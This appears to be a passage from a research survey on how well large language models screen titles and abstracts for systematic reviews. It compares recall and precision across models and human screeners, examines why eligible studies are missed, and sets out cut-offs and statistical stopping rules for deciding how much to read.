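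The mix of papers in the test affects precision even more than recall. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) first tested six models on a sample of 800 records, 271 of them relevant, from all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of Cochrane's database. They then tested five of the models on the full search results, which contained the same 271 relevant records among 119,695, so the share of relevant records fell from 34% to 0.2%.

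Recall on the full set ranged from 76% to 100%, similar to the sample. Precision had ranged from 46% to 93% on the sample but fell to between 0.4% and 10% on the full set. A balanced sample can therefore make a very lenient screen look practical. GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, found every relevant record in the sample but discarded only 39% of the irrelevant ones. At that rate, it would keep about 72,000 records from the full set for people to read.

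Newer models can miss more eligible studies than older ones. Huotala and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a sample of 1,726 papers from their benchmark. Recall ranged from 33% to 48%, compared with 41% to 64% for seven older models. On average, the newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers and the older ones missed 49%.

The newer models seem to be stricter rather than less able. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest precision of all 15 models, at 75%, but found only 38% of the relevant papers. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* describes a similar difference, recommending GPT-5 for avoiding false alarms and Gemini 2.5 Pro for avoiding misses. If strictness is the main problem, a more lenient instruction might recover many of the missed papers.

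Huotala and colleagues ran most of the newer models at a low reasoning setting and kept the prompt from their earlier tests, so these figures may understate what the models can do. Developers had also released more capable models by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a newer model will miss fewer eligible studies.

### How many studies people miss

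Measurements of human screeners vary almost as widely. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarizes three earlier studies, whose participants ranged from experienced reviewers to students. Sanghera and colleagues had three researchers screen their sample of 800 records separately. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by four organizations that publish evidence reviews, cites an estimate for abstract screening by one person.

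| Who screened | Eligible studies missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One person, in earlier studies | 10% to 53% | *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* |
| One person, estimate for rapid reviews | 13% | Flemyng and colleagues |
| One person, sample from 23 Cochrane reviews | 22.5% to 28% | Sanghera and colleagues |
| Two people, five reviews in the otto-SR test | 18.3% | Cao |
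| Two people, in earlier studies | 0% to 1% | *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* |

One person working alone probably misses between a tenth and a quarter of eligible studies, and sometimes far more. The two figures for pairs are harder to reconcile because one is at least 18 times the other.

Much of the difference may come from how the researchers defined an eligible study. In the earlier studies, reviewers identified eligible studies by reading full texts, which they normally did only if someone had kept the abstract. A study that both screeners discarded was therefore unlikely to count as a miss, which makes the pair look more accurate than it was. The people in the otto-SR test were screening for someone else's review and probably knew less about the subject than the original authors. Whenever they rejected a study that those authors had included, it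 counted as a miss. A rate of 18% may therefore be too high for an expert team working on its own review, while 0% to 1% is probably too low.

If two of the three researchers in the test by Sanghera and colleagues had worked as a pair, kept every record that either selected, and made independent mistakes, they would have missed roughly 6% to 7% of the eligible studies. Real pairs make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

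On these numbers, a good model can match or beat one human screener. In the sample of 800, GPT-4o found 91% of the relevant records and the best of the three researchers found 77.5%, although GPT-4o also kept more irrelevant ones. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) found that human screeners and GPT-5.4 performed about equally, at 82% to 83%, in a review on the meaning of eye gaze.

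### Marking models against human decisions

Most of these evaluations treat the decisions of a review's authors as correct, which gives the authors perfect recall by definition. Sanghera and colleagues explicitly credited them with 100%. If a model finds an eligible study that the authors overlooked, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm unless someone checks it, as Cao and colleagues did.

A human answer key can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 studies are eligible and human reviewers found 80 of them. The other 20 have vague abstracts that mislead both people and models. A model finds 78 of the reviewers' 80 studies but only 4 of the other 20. Its measured recall is 97.5% (78 of 80), but its true recall is 82% (82 of 100). The evaluation would also count the 4 extra studies as errors.

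SciLitBench has a related weakness, because its models helped create the answer key. Apart from the random 500, Zabaleta and Lin did not read the records that their combination of models discarded, and counted them all as irrelevant. A model that makes the same mistakes as the combination will therefore score too well.

Measured recall also depends on which human decision researchers compare the model with. Screeners keep many doubtful abstracts that they reject after reading the full text. A model that discards these papers earlier does no harm to the review, but its recall falls if it is compared with everything people kept at the abstract stage. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept all the studies that ended up in a review of treatments for anhedonia (the inability to feel pleasure). Measured against the abstracts that people had kept, its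 recall varied from 58% to 100% across updates of the review.

Oami and colleagues found a smaller gap for GPT-4o, with a recall of 85% for the final studies and 75% for the abstracts that people had kept. Gemini and Claude each had almost the same recall on both lists. For a review team, the final list is the more useful standard for measuring recall because it determines which studies enter the analysis.

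Finally, a model may have already seen the answers, because published reviews list the studies they include and these lists can end up in training data. Adam and colleagues guarded against this by choosing reviews published after their models' training data ended. Sanghera and colleagues used reviews from 2023, and some of the models they tested came out in 2024, so part of the recall they measured could come from memorized lists. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in their data.

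### Whether models already outperform people

Cao's conference abstract describes otto-SR's performance as "superhuman". The argument for this is that a model should be judged against what people achieve in practice, and people missed 18% of eligible studies in the otto-SR test. Cao also estimates that otto-SR did about 12 years of one person's work on the Cochrane reviews in two days, and a review that takes more than a year to finish misses studies published in the meantime. The full paper's current abstract is more restrained and describes the models' performance as high.

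*Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, a 2025 review, reports that several approaches exceed 95% recall but that none consistently reaches the 99% it sets as the requirement for replacing human screeners. Most of the people in the table above would also fall short of 99%. Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract to find every study, though they expect this to change as models improve.

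Models that find most eligible studies on average can still miss many in a particular review. The models that Huotala and colleagues tested missed 18% of the relevant papers in one review and 85% in another, and a team starting a new review can't know in advance which result its own will be closer to. Sanghera and colleagues, whose results favour the models, also recommend testing them on the review's subject before letting them screen alone.

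The joint statement from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence takes a similar position. It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that this will not undermine the review's methods or conclusions. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the process. Authors have to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including the version used and the evidence that it suits their review. If the evidence is limited, they may need to pilot the tool on their own material first. The statement sets no minimum recall but calls for authors to consider who will use the review and how much error those users can tolerate.

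These rules draw on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for review authors, software developers, publishers and others. RAISE also covers how to build and evaluate tools. The statement calls on developers to publish how their tools work, how they tested them and where they fail. It also encourages evaluations by researchers with no stake in the product.

Published evaluations often fall short of this. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, conclude that the studies rarely describe safeguards that others can verify. However, in slides hosted by the National Academies, Jo-Ana Chase and Sean Gardner of Cochrane give Otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, where the highest score among the nine tools listed is 8.

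The two sides disagree less about how to use the models than the word "superhuman" suggests. Cao and colleagues had two people check every discrepancy in the Cochrane reviews. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that a model acting as second reader could reduce the 13% risk of wrongly excluding a study when one person screens alone.

Opinions differ on whether the existing tests are enough to let a model exclude studies by itself. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is a protocol for a study that could help answer this by comparing several AI tools with the usual human process inside real Cochrane reviews. The researchers can add or drop tools as results come in, so they don't have to restart the study whenever a new model appears. They plan to measure both the number of errors and their effect on each review.

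## Why models discard items they should keep

A screening system can discard a relevant item because the model misjudged the text, the model never received the decisive part of the text, or the software lost the model's answer. Using a better model reduces misjudgements but can't make up for a missing abstract.

### Text that never reaches the model

Many database records have no abstract. *SESR-Eval* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of 24 software engineering reviews described earlier, reports that 5,418 papers (13.6%) still had no abstract after an attempt to retrieve the missing ones. The researchers removed these papers before testing the models, so the benchmark's recall figures don't cover them. A screen used in practice would have to handle such records. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, 2,375 of 45,855 records lacked a title, an abstract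 or keywords.

The tests by Adam and colleagues give a rough idea of how much recall drops when a model has no abstract to read. Average recall was 86.6% when the models read only abstracts, which implies about 81% when they read only titles. The gap may differ for a stricter or newer model.

Software may also cut off a long text. *Improving Systematic Review Updates With Natural Language Processing* used an older type of language model that accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Of its 1,517 articles, 50 exceeded the limit, including two eligible ones. *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource* reports that a similar model received many abstracts with the end missing.

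Current models accept long texts, but the people running them may set a lower limit. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, researchers limited Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 16,384 tokens to suit their computer, although both can take up to 128,000. Most journal articles fit within the lower limit, but some long ones don't. The researchers also converted articles to plain text, which can scramble tables and drop figures, though they attributed the misses to other causes in their error analysis.

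### Limits in the surrounding software

The clearest evidence that software settings can cause misses comes from computer security. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about cyberattacks from computer logs. An attack can leave traces among thousands of routine entries, far more than most models can read at once. The system therefore runs a fixed set of searches over the logs, summarizes the results in short blocks of text, and gives the model only the blocks closest in meaning to each question.

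The researchers tested eight models on 17 cases with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had the highest average recall, at 94%. Recall here means the share of known answers, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that the model gave. It doesn't measure how many documents a screen kept, but the software limits would affect a document screen in much the same way.

In the largest case, with about 48,000 log entries and three infected computers, the software originally limited each prompt to 20,000 characters. Raising the limit to 60,000 increased recall from 27% to 98%. In another case, Claude's recall rose from 50% to 100% when the software passed it seven blocks of text per question instead of three. In a third case, each search returned only its ten most frequent results, so the address of an eleventh server used by the attackers never reached the model.

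The researchers chose these individual cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such limits matter. But a team that saw only the 27% might have blamed the model and paid for a more expensive one, which would have received the same incomplete text.

Cadet and colleagues also tried giving the models raw log entries, starting with the earliest, until no more would fit. In a case with 3,694 entries, Claude received 158 and the OpenAI models only 22. The early entries mostly recorded computers starting up normally. Every model identified the victim's computer, but none found the attackers' servers or websites, which appeared only later in the logs.

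Sending more text doesn't always help. When the researchers increased the number of blocks from seven to 14, average recall stayed at 94% for Claude but fell from 69% to 64% for GPT-4o. A team therefore needs to test how much text to send, using its own material.

### Facts that the text leaves out or only implies

Even when a model receives the whole text, the text may not contain the deciding fact. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined cases where people and models disagreed. In a review about time pressure, one abstract mentioned time pressure only in its results, which listed "competition, time pressure, and an engaging environment" as helping people develop skills. The human screeners kept the paper, but both models rejected it.

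In another review, the models rejected several papers about people disengaging from a project or interacting within it, because the abstracts didn't use the words "participation" or "contribution". Human readers recognized the subject from context. A model that depends on expected words can also miss a safety report, for example when a patient describes yellow skin without mentioning the liver.

A model may reject a relevant study because the abstract leaves out an outcome. *LitAutoScreener* describes a 2024 DeepSeek model that rejected a trial of a vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus. Short abstracts often omit safety results that appear in the full paper, so the human reviewers kept such trials even when the abstract didn't mention safety. The researchers think the model also failed to understand the study design, although the title described it as randomized and placebo-controlled.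 We can't tell from one example which explanation is right.

Models may also fail to draw simple inferences from information in the text. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* analyzes errors in screening both abstracts and full texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected studies of people over 40 or over 70 when the review asked for adults aged 18 or older. It also failed to infer that patients taking osteoporosis drugs probably had osteoporosis. Llama 3.1 had trouble when a study described its comparison group only as receiving "standard care". The researchers conclude that missing information alone did not explain most of the errors.

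### Vague criteria and strict readings

The instructions can also cause misses. Reviewers often write criteria for colleagues who already know the subject. In software engineering, CI usually means continuous integration, but in statistics it means confidence interval. Huotala and colleagues warn that a model may confuse the two and misjudge a paper, so they spelled out abbreviations in the criteria. They also split long criteria into separate rules and removed criteria that a model can't check from a title and abstract, such as the year of publication.

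Splitting a criterion can introduce an error if the software then requires every part to be true. Qwen 2.5 made the same error on unsplit criteria in the five-review study. Some of these criteria required only one of several treatments or outcomes, but the model rejected papers that did not include all of them.

People can struggle with the same wording. Lee and Kim (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen 436 records for *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, and it discarded 339. The review covered people whose blood sugar is high but below the level for diabetes. One criterion excluded studies that used a glucose monitor only as a secondary measurement and whose main outcome was unrelated to blood sugar control or diabetes prevention.

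The model discarded a trial that tested whether eating almonds before meals improves blood sugar. When the two authors later rechecked a sample of the discards, they initially excluded this trial too, citing the criterion about secondary measurements. They then decided that the monitor did measure a clinical outcome and added the trial to the review. A clearer criterion might have prevented the mistake, whereas a second human reader might have rejected the trial too, as the authors first did.

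### When a model ignores the instruction to keep doubtful items

When facts are missing, telling the model to keep anything it can't confidently rule out can work well. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" for each record, and the researchers kept every "yes" and "maybe". These included all 13 studies that people finally selected, along with 96 others.

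Models vary widely in how closely they follow such an instruction. In the five-review study, all three models were instructed to reject a paper only if the title or abstract clearly contradicted a criterion, and to assume that missing details might appear in the full text. Qwen 2.5 still missed 33 of the 181 eligible papers at the abstract stage, while Gemini 2.0 Flash missed only 2.

A model can also follow the instruction perfectly and still miss a paper, because the instruction helps only if the model identifies the case as uncertain. If it confidently classifies a study of people over 70 as not being a study of adults, it will find a clear contradiction and reject the paper.

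### The Würzburg study

In 2026, Figalová and colleagues at the University of Würzburg compared people and models on the same material. Their review asked how people interpret each other's gaze. It is hard to tell from an abstract whether a paper addresses this question, since the paper may use eye tracking without studying what a gaze means, or study its meaning without using that term.

The search returned 5,291 records, and the review lead removed 4,160 with clearly irrelevant titles, leaving 1,131 for the comparison. The review lead screened all of these, and four psychology students divided the same records among themselves as a second human workflow. The researchers also ran the records through ChatGPT and Gemini seven times in March 2026, using the ordinary web interfaces. People and models could mark a record as unclear, which counted as keeping it.

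The team then sought the full text of every record kept by either human workflow or by one of two model runs chosen in advance. They obtained 859 papers, and the review lead judged 316 of them eligible.

| Who screened | Records kept | Eligible records missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 477 | 54 | 82.9% |
| Four students | 509 | 56 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 | 493 | 55 | 82.6% |
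| GPT-5.4, same procedure repeated | 509 | 54 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ten records at a time | 503 | 64 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 391 | 105 | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 641 | 51 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 714 | 72 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 667 | 107 | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 matched the human screeners only when it worked through smaller groups of records. When it received all 1,131 at once, it missed almost twice as many eligible records as it did with files of about 100. It also kept fewer records overall, so it may have become stricter. Greater strictness can't explain the result for Gemini 3, which kept 59% of all records when it received them together but found only 66% of the eligible ones. Keeping 59% at random would have found about 59% of the eligible records.

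The researchers did not vary the model, date and procedure independently, so they don't claim that the larger input caused the extra misses. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with ten records at a time than with 100, so smaller groups were not always better.

The records that each workflow missed overlapped only partly. All nine workflows kept 84 of the 316 eligible records, and eight of the nine kept another 91. Seven others were kept by just one workflow each, always a human one, and for six of them it was the review lead's. This may overstate the human advantage, because the review lead later decided which papers were eligible.

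Figalová and colleagues didn't analyse what the missed records had in common. Given the subject, many may have studied the meaning of gaze without describing it that way, but nobody has tested this. The count may also leave out some eligible papers, because the team couldn't obtain the full text of 63 records and didn't seek it for another 209. All four workflows used to decide which full texts to seek had rejected those 209. GPT-5.4 later kept 13 of them when it worked through ten records at a time. On a second look, 11 of the 13 were clearly irrelevant, but the other two would have needed a full reading.

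### Large batches and unusable answers

A more controlled experiment shows that batch size alone can matter. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* used 790 records, 93 of them relevant, from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack. The researchers kept the instructions and record order fixed and changed only how many records they sent at once. They ran each combination of model and batch size ten times.

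GPT-5 mini found 99% of the relevant records in batches of 100, 88% in batches of 200 and only 48% in batches of 400. Even the batches of 400 probably fitted within the model's official input limit of 400,000 tokens, since that many abstracts of ordinary length take up well under half of it. Fitting the text into the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% even with all 790 records in one prompt. The experiment covers a single review, so the batch size at which a model starts to fail may differ in others.

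GPT-5 mini still returned a complete, correctly formatted table for each batch of 400 records, but it missed about half of the relevant ones. Software that checks only the format would have accepted these answers. The larger GPT-5 failed more visibly, returning no usable table for batches of 400 even after several attempts. The researchers' software compared the number of rows in the answer with the number of records sent, so it recorded a failure.

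A program that counted missing answers as rejections would have lost about 47 relevant records with each failed batch of 400. Cadet and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Their software's 2,000-token limit cut some answers short, and doubling the limit solved this.

Copying decisions can also introduce errors. When GPT-5.4 screened ten records at a time in the Würzburg study, it first displayed its decisions in the conversation and later wrote them into a spreadsheet. The researchers did not compare every row with the original decision, so they can't rule out that a few were changed in copying.

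### Random and systematic misses

Some misses are random, meaning the same model with the same instructions would keep the record on another attempt. Others are systematic, and the model discards the record almost every time. Repeating the screen can recover only the random misses.

The Würzburg team repeated one GPT-5.4 procedure a day later with the same files and instructions. The two runs had almost identical recall and agreed on 91.7% of the 1,131 records. But they disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones:

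| Eligible records | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept by both runs | 247 |
| Kept only by the first run | 14 |
| Kept only by the second run | 15 |
| Missed by both runs | 40 |

If the misses had been random and equally likely for every eligible record, only about nine records would have been missed by both runs. Both runs missed the same 40, so most of the misses look systematic.

Both runs may still have missed some of the 40 records by chance. Suppose that GPT-5.4 decides certain eligible records as if by tossing a coin. The two runs would disagree on half of these, so the 29 disagreements would correspond to about 58 such records. Both runs would miss a quarter of them, or about 15. That leaves about 25 eligible records that the model would reject every time, so repeat runs could not raise recall above roughly 92%. This estimate is rough, because the chance of rejection probably varies more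 among real records. The true maximum may also be lower, because the count excludes eligible papers that every workflow rejected.

A second model may miss many of the same records as the first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, both working with files of about 100 records, missed 21 of the same eligible records. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 13. This overlap limits how many of the first model's misses a second model can catch. The next section compares the gains from different pairs of readers.

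Many teams try to remove random variation by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word every time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that many models still changed some of their decisions across five runs at this setting, so a team can't assume that a second run would match the first. The models included older ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, so the amount of variation may differ today.

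Consistency doesn't make a screen more accurate. In the five-review study, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers in three runs on the full texts because the researchers had fixed the starting number that controls random choices. Qwen missed 10% to 33% of the eligible papers, depending on the review, and it missed the same ones in every run, so repeating the run didn't recover any of them.

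Changing the screening procedure may recover papers that repeating the same procedure can't. In the stem cell experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash found about 85% of the relevant records when it read records one at a time, with very little variation over ten runs. The low variation suggests that it missed mostly the same records each time, although the published averages don't prove this. When it read records in batches of 200, it found 98%.

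In the earlier liver injury example, losing every report of one kind delayed the warning far more than losing reports at random. Rerunning a screen that loses every report of one kind would not reveal the problem.

### Other languages and unfamiliar events

There is much less evidence on whether models miss more items in languages other than English. The five-review study included only three eligible papers in other languages, too few to support a general conclusion about any of the models tested on them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 found all three, while Qwen 2.5 found one.

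*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a 2025 review, found one study that compared full-text screening of English journal articles, articles in other languages, and reports published outside journals. The study used 50 documents of each type, and error rates ranged from 4% to 46%. These rates combine false alarms and misses, so they don't show how many relevant papers a model would lose in each language.

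People sometimes exclude studies in other languages by rule. Lee and Kim left out three otherwise eligible studies because the full text was available only in Chinese. They acknowledge that this may underrepresent research from China. Using a model that reads Chinese perfectly would not have kept these studies in the review unless Lee and Kim had also changed the rule.

The evidence that models discard reports of unfamiliar kinds of events is mostly indirect. Llama 3.1 failed to recognize some emulated trials, which use existing health records to imitate a randomized trial. Qwen 2.5 did not recognize a common procedure for opening blocked heart arteries as a valid treatment for patients with artery disease. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may recognize more, but a safety report can describe something that is absent from every model's training data.

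The software around the model can make this worse. Cadet and colleagues wrote their log searches for the types of attack in their tests and checked them against known attacks. They note that a new type of attack would require new searches. Without them, traces of the attack may never reach the model. None of these studies measured recall separately for unfamiliar events, which are the ones a safety screen most needs to catch.

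## Trading recall against reading time

If the deciding fact never reaches the model, no change to how its answer is used will reliably recover the item. People can recover many other misses by reading more. They can lower the cut-off, read further down a ranked list, or keep every item that any of several readers would keep. The amount of extra reading needed to find one more relevant item varies widely.

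### Moving the cut-off

Sciurti and colleagues asked three small 2024 models to rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that each record belonged in the review. Each cut-off on this scale gives a level of recall and a number of records to read. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and lowering the cut-off moves the team along it towards higher recall and more reading.

The researchers chose cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75 in advance. One of their reviews, on vitamins and COVID-19, had 7,693 records. At cut-offs of 25 and 50, the models kept 87.5% to 93.1% of the records that people had selected for full-text reading. At 75 they kept only 73.6% to 91.7%, but each model discarded more than 90% of the irrelevant records.

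Moving a cut-off changes which records are kept only if some ratings fall between the old and new values. In the review of resistant bacteria, Llama 3.1 8B kept most of the records, and about the same share at all three cut-offs, so it must have given almost no ratings between 25 and 75. Its best balance between recall and specificity in that review was at a cut-off of 97, compared with 55 and 65 in the other two. For Gemma 2 9B, the best balance was at 35, 55 or 75, depending on the review.

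A team therefore can't safely copy a cut-off from another model or review. These "best" cut-offs also give recall and specificity equal weight, and the researchers could calculate them only because they already knew which records were relevant.

*TiAb Review Plugin* gives enough detail to work out what a lower cut-off costs. Its developers tested recent models on 1,993 records about animal models of depression, 280 of them relevant. The counts below follow from the recall and precision they report for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model:

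| Cut-off | Recall | Relevant records kept | False alarms | Records to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 249 | 96 | 345 |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 273 | 429 | 702 |

The lower cut-off finds 24 more relevant records and adds 333 false alarms, or about 14 for each extra relevant record. At 89 seconds per record, reading those false alarms takes about 21 minutes for each extra relevant record. Most review teams would gladly spend that time.

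The added reading time is this low partly because 14% of the records were relevant. If only 1% had been, the same change in recall and specificity would have added about 225 false alarms, or five and a half hours of reading, for each relevant record found.

These results also help explain why newer models sometimes miss more records. At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, recall fell from 96.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 88.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although both models had instructions to include a record when in doubt. Lowering the cut-off recovered the lost recall, so much of the drop came from stricter scoring. But at any given recall, the newer models were no more precise than Gemini 3.0 Flash. The comparison covers one dataset and one prompt, and the developers had tuned Gemini 3.0 Flash's settings on the same records.

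Settings other than the cut-off can also change the balance between recall and precision. When the developers raised GPT-5.6's reasoning effort from none to medium, its recall fell from 92.9% to 91.4% and its precision rose from 49.1% to 64.3%. It gave about 127 fewer false alarms but missed four more relevant records. A team that changes such a setting to improve accuracy may not realize that it has also made the screen stricter.

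A cut-off can also determine which records are checked again. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) describes a method that sends a record to a stronger model only if the first model's confidence in its decision is below 0.9. This saves money, but a relevant record that the first model rejects with high confidence never reaches the stronger model.

### Whether ratings behave like probabilities

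If a rating of 0.1 meant a 10% chance of being relevant, a team could take its cut-off directly from the break-even formula. A simple check is to look at the records rated 0.5 or higher. If the ratings were true probabilities, at least half of these records would be relevant.

The browser tool's developers tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on five sepsis reviews and found that only 2% to 15% of the records it rated 0.5 or higher were relevant. The small models that Sciurti and colleagues tested did little better. Of the records those models rated 75 or higher, people had selected at most 26% for full-text reading. Some of this over-inclusion may be deliberate, since telling a model to include doubtful records encourages high ratings.

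Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better on the depression records. About 72% of the records it rated 0.5 or higher were relevant, compared with 7% of those rated between 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.5% of those rated below 0.05. All three figures are consistent with the ratings being true probabilities. But good results on one collection don't guarantee good results on another. Gemini 3.0 Flash also passed the simple check on the depression records, since 53% of those it rated 0.5 or higher were relevant and at least half should be. It then failed the same check badly on the sepsis reviews, where relevant records were much rarer.

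Ratings can also be too coarse for the cut-off a team needs. *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening* reports that three older GPT models, the newest from late 2023, generally gave scores in steps of 0.1. A team that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm needs a cut-off of about 0.01, but this scale has no scores between 0 and 0.1. The safe cut-off also varied by model, with the oldest first missing a relevant record at 0.4 and the newest at 0.7.

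### How much reading a ranking can save

Researchers usually measure the value of a ranking by the *work saved over sampling* at 95% recall. Readers start with the highest-rated record and continue until they have found 95% of the relevant ones. The measure is the share of records still unread at that point, minus 5%, because someone reading in random order would need to read about 95% of the records to find as many and would leave about 5% unread.

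In the browser tool's test on fluid therapy for sepsis, one review had 2,253 records, 41 of them relevant, so finding 95% of the relevant records means finding 39. The reported saving was 89.3%, so 94.3% of the records were still unread when readers reached the 39th relevant one. They would have read about 128 records, which takes just over three hours, instead of spending 56 hours reading them all.

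Another of the five reviews, on sodium bicarbonate, had a saving of 46.3%. Readers would have read about 505 of its 1,038 records. The model, prompt and general subject were the same, so the difference came from the review itself.

These savings are calculated with hindsight. Someone reading the 2,253 records would not have known that 41 were relevant, or that they should stop after finding the 39th. The actual saving depends on the rule used to decide when to stop without this knowledge.

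### Simple stopping rules

One common rule is to stop after a certain number of irrelevant records in a row. Another is to read a random sample first, estimate how many relevant records the whole collection contains, and stop after finding that many. A third is to read a share of the list chosen in advance.

In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) tested all three rules in 35,000 simulated screenings of five published reviews. They used ASReview, which updates its ranking after each human decision. None of the rules reliably found every relevant study.

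Readers had to go through an average of 2.9% of the records in one review and 76.9% in another to find all the relevant ones, so no fixed share could suit both. Within a single review of 2,873 records, the share ranged from 4% to 60%, depending on which records the researchers first used to train the tool.

Estimating the total number of relevant studies from a sample gave exactly the right number in only 2% of the simulations. In about 40% the estimate was too high, so readers would have gone through the entire list looking for studies that didn't exist. In the remaining 58% they would have stopped early and missed at least one study, and in one simulation they would have missed 84.

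Stopping after a set number of irrelevant records in a row can miss relevant studies because they can be far apart. The longest gap between two relevant studies averaged 2% of all records in one review and 31% in another. Kempny and colleagues also describe a real review whose team stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, having read about 2,900 of more than 35,000. The team later checked the reference lists of the included studies and found relevant papers among the records it had excluded.

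The simple rules often miss even a target of 95% recall, which is less strict than finding every study. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested them on 21 datasets. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the 95% target in 39% of the runs. The rule based on an initial sample missed it in about 40% of the runs and most often saved no work.

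Neither study used a language model to rank the records, but GPT-5 also left some included studies far down its rankings of Cochrane abstracts.

### A statistical stopping rule

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a rule that tests whether the team has reached its target. It works like this:

1. The team sets a target, such as 95% recall, and the risk it will accept of stopping too early, such as 5%.
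2. People read down the ranked list until relevant records become rare.
3. They then read the remaining records in random order.
4. After each record, software calculates how likely it would be to find so few relevant records in this random sample if recall were still below the target. When that probability falls below 5%, the team stops.

Let R be the number of relevant records found in the ranked list, k the number found since random reading began, and T the target recall. The team has missed its target if the records left at the start of random reading included at least K relevant ones, where:

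K = ⌊(R + k) / T − R + 1⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If N records were left and the team has read n of them at random without finding a relevant one, the probability in step 4 is about (1 − n/N)^K. If the team has found some, the probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement.

One of the datasets contained 5,999 records, 47 of them relevant. After 970 records, readers had found 45, or 96%. With a target of 95%, K is 3, so the team has to rule out three or more relevant records among the other 5,029. Even if it finds no more relevant records, it must read about 3,180 of them before the probability drops below 5%. If it finds one of the two remaining relevant records, the number rises to about 3,780. At 89 seconds per record, finding the 45 relevant records took about 24 hours, and confirming that this was enough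 would take at least another 78.

The rule requires less reading when there are more relevant records. In a proton therapy dataset with 240 relevant records, the team only had to rule out that 13 or more remained among 3,369 records, which requires reading at least about 690 of them.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested a quicker version that treats the most recently read part of the ranked list as a random sample. This should overestimate how many relevant records remain, because the records already read are more likely to be relevant than the unread ones ranked below them.

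| Stopping rule | Reading saved on average | Runs that missed 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 41% | 39% |
| Statistical rule with random reading | 15% | 3.3% |
| Statistical rule applied to the ranked list | 17% | 1.0% |

Under the rule with random reading, a team whose model ranks badly reads more but still has about the same chance of reaching its target. This makes the rule suitable for rankings by language models, whose performance varies widely between reviews. The rule has a theoretical weakness, because testing again after every record gives more chances to stop too early by luck. The researchers did not correct for this, though their simulations suggest that the effect is small.

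The rule saves almost no reading when relevant items are very rare. With fewer than 19 relevant items in total, missing even one puts recall below 95%. K is then 1, and the team has to read 95% of the remaining items to be 95% sure that none is relevant. To save much more, a hospital looking for a dozen serious events in a month's incident reports would have to accept a lower recall target, accept more risk, or test several months' reports together.

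Two papers question whether recall is the right target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision at hand, since further reading may not change the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also accounts for the decision-maker's costs and risks.

Stopping once the estimate stabilizes makes sense for a review that estimates one number, because most missed studies barely change the result. But a ranking may put similar studies first, so the estimate can look stable until a different kind of study appears. The approach is also hard to apply to a search for unknown side effects, where there is no estimate to stabilize and a single report may matter.

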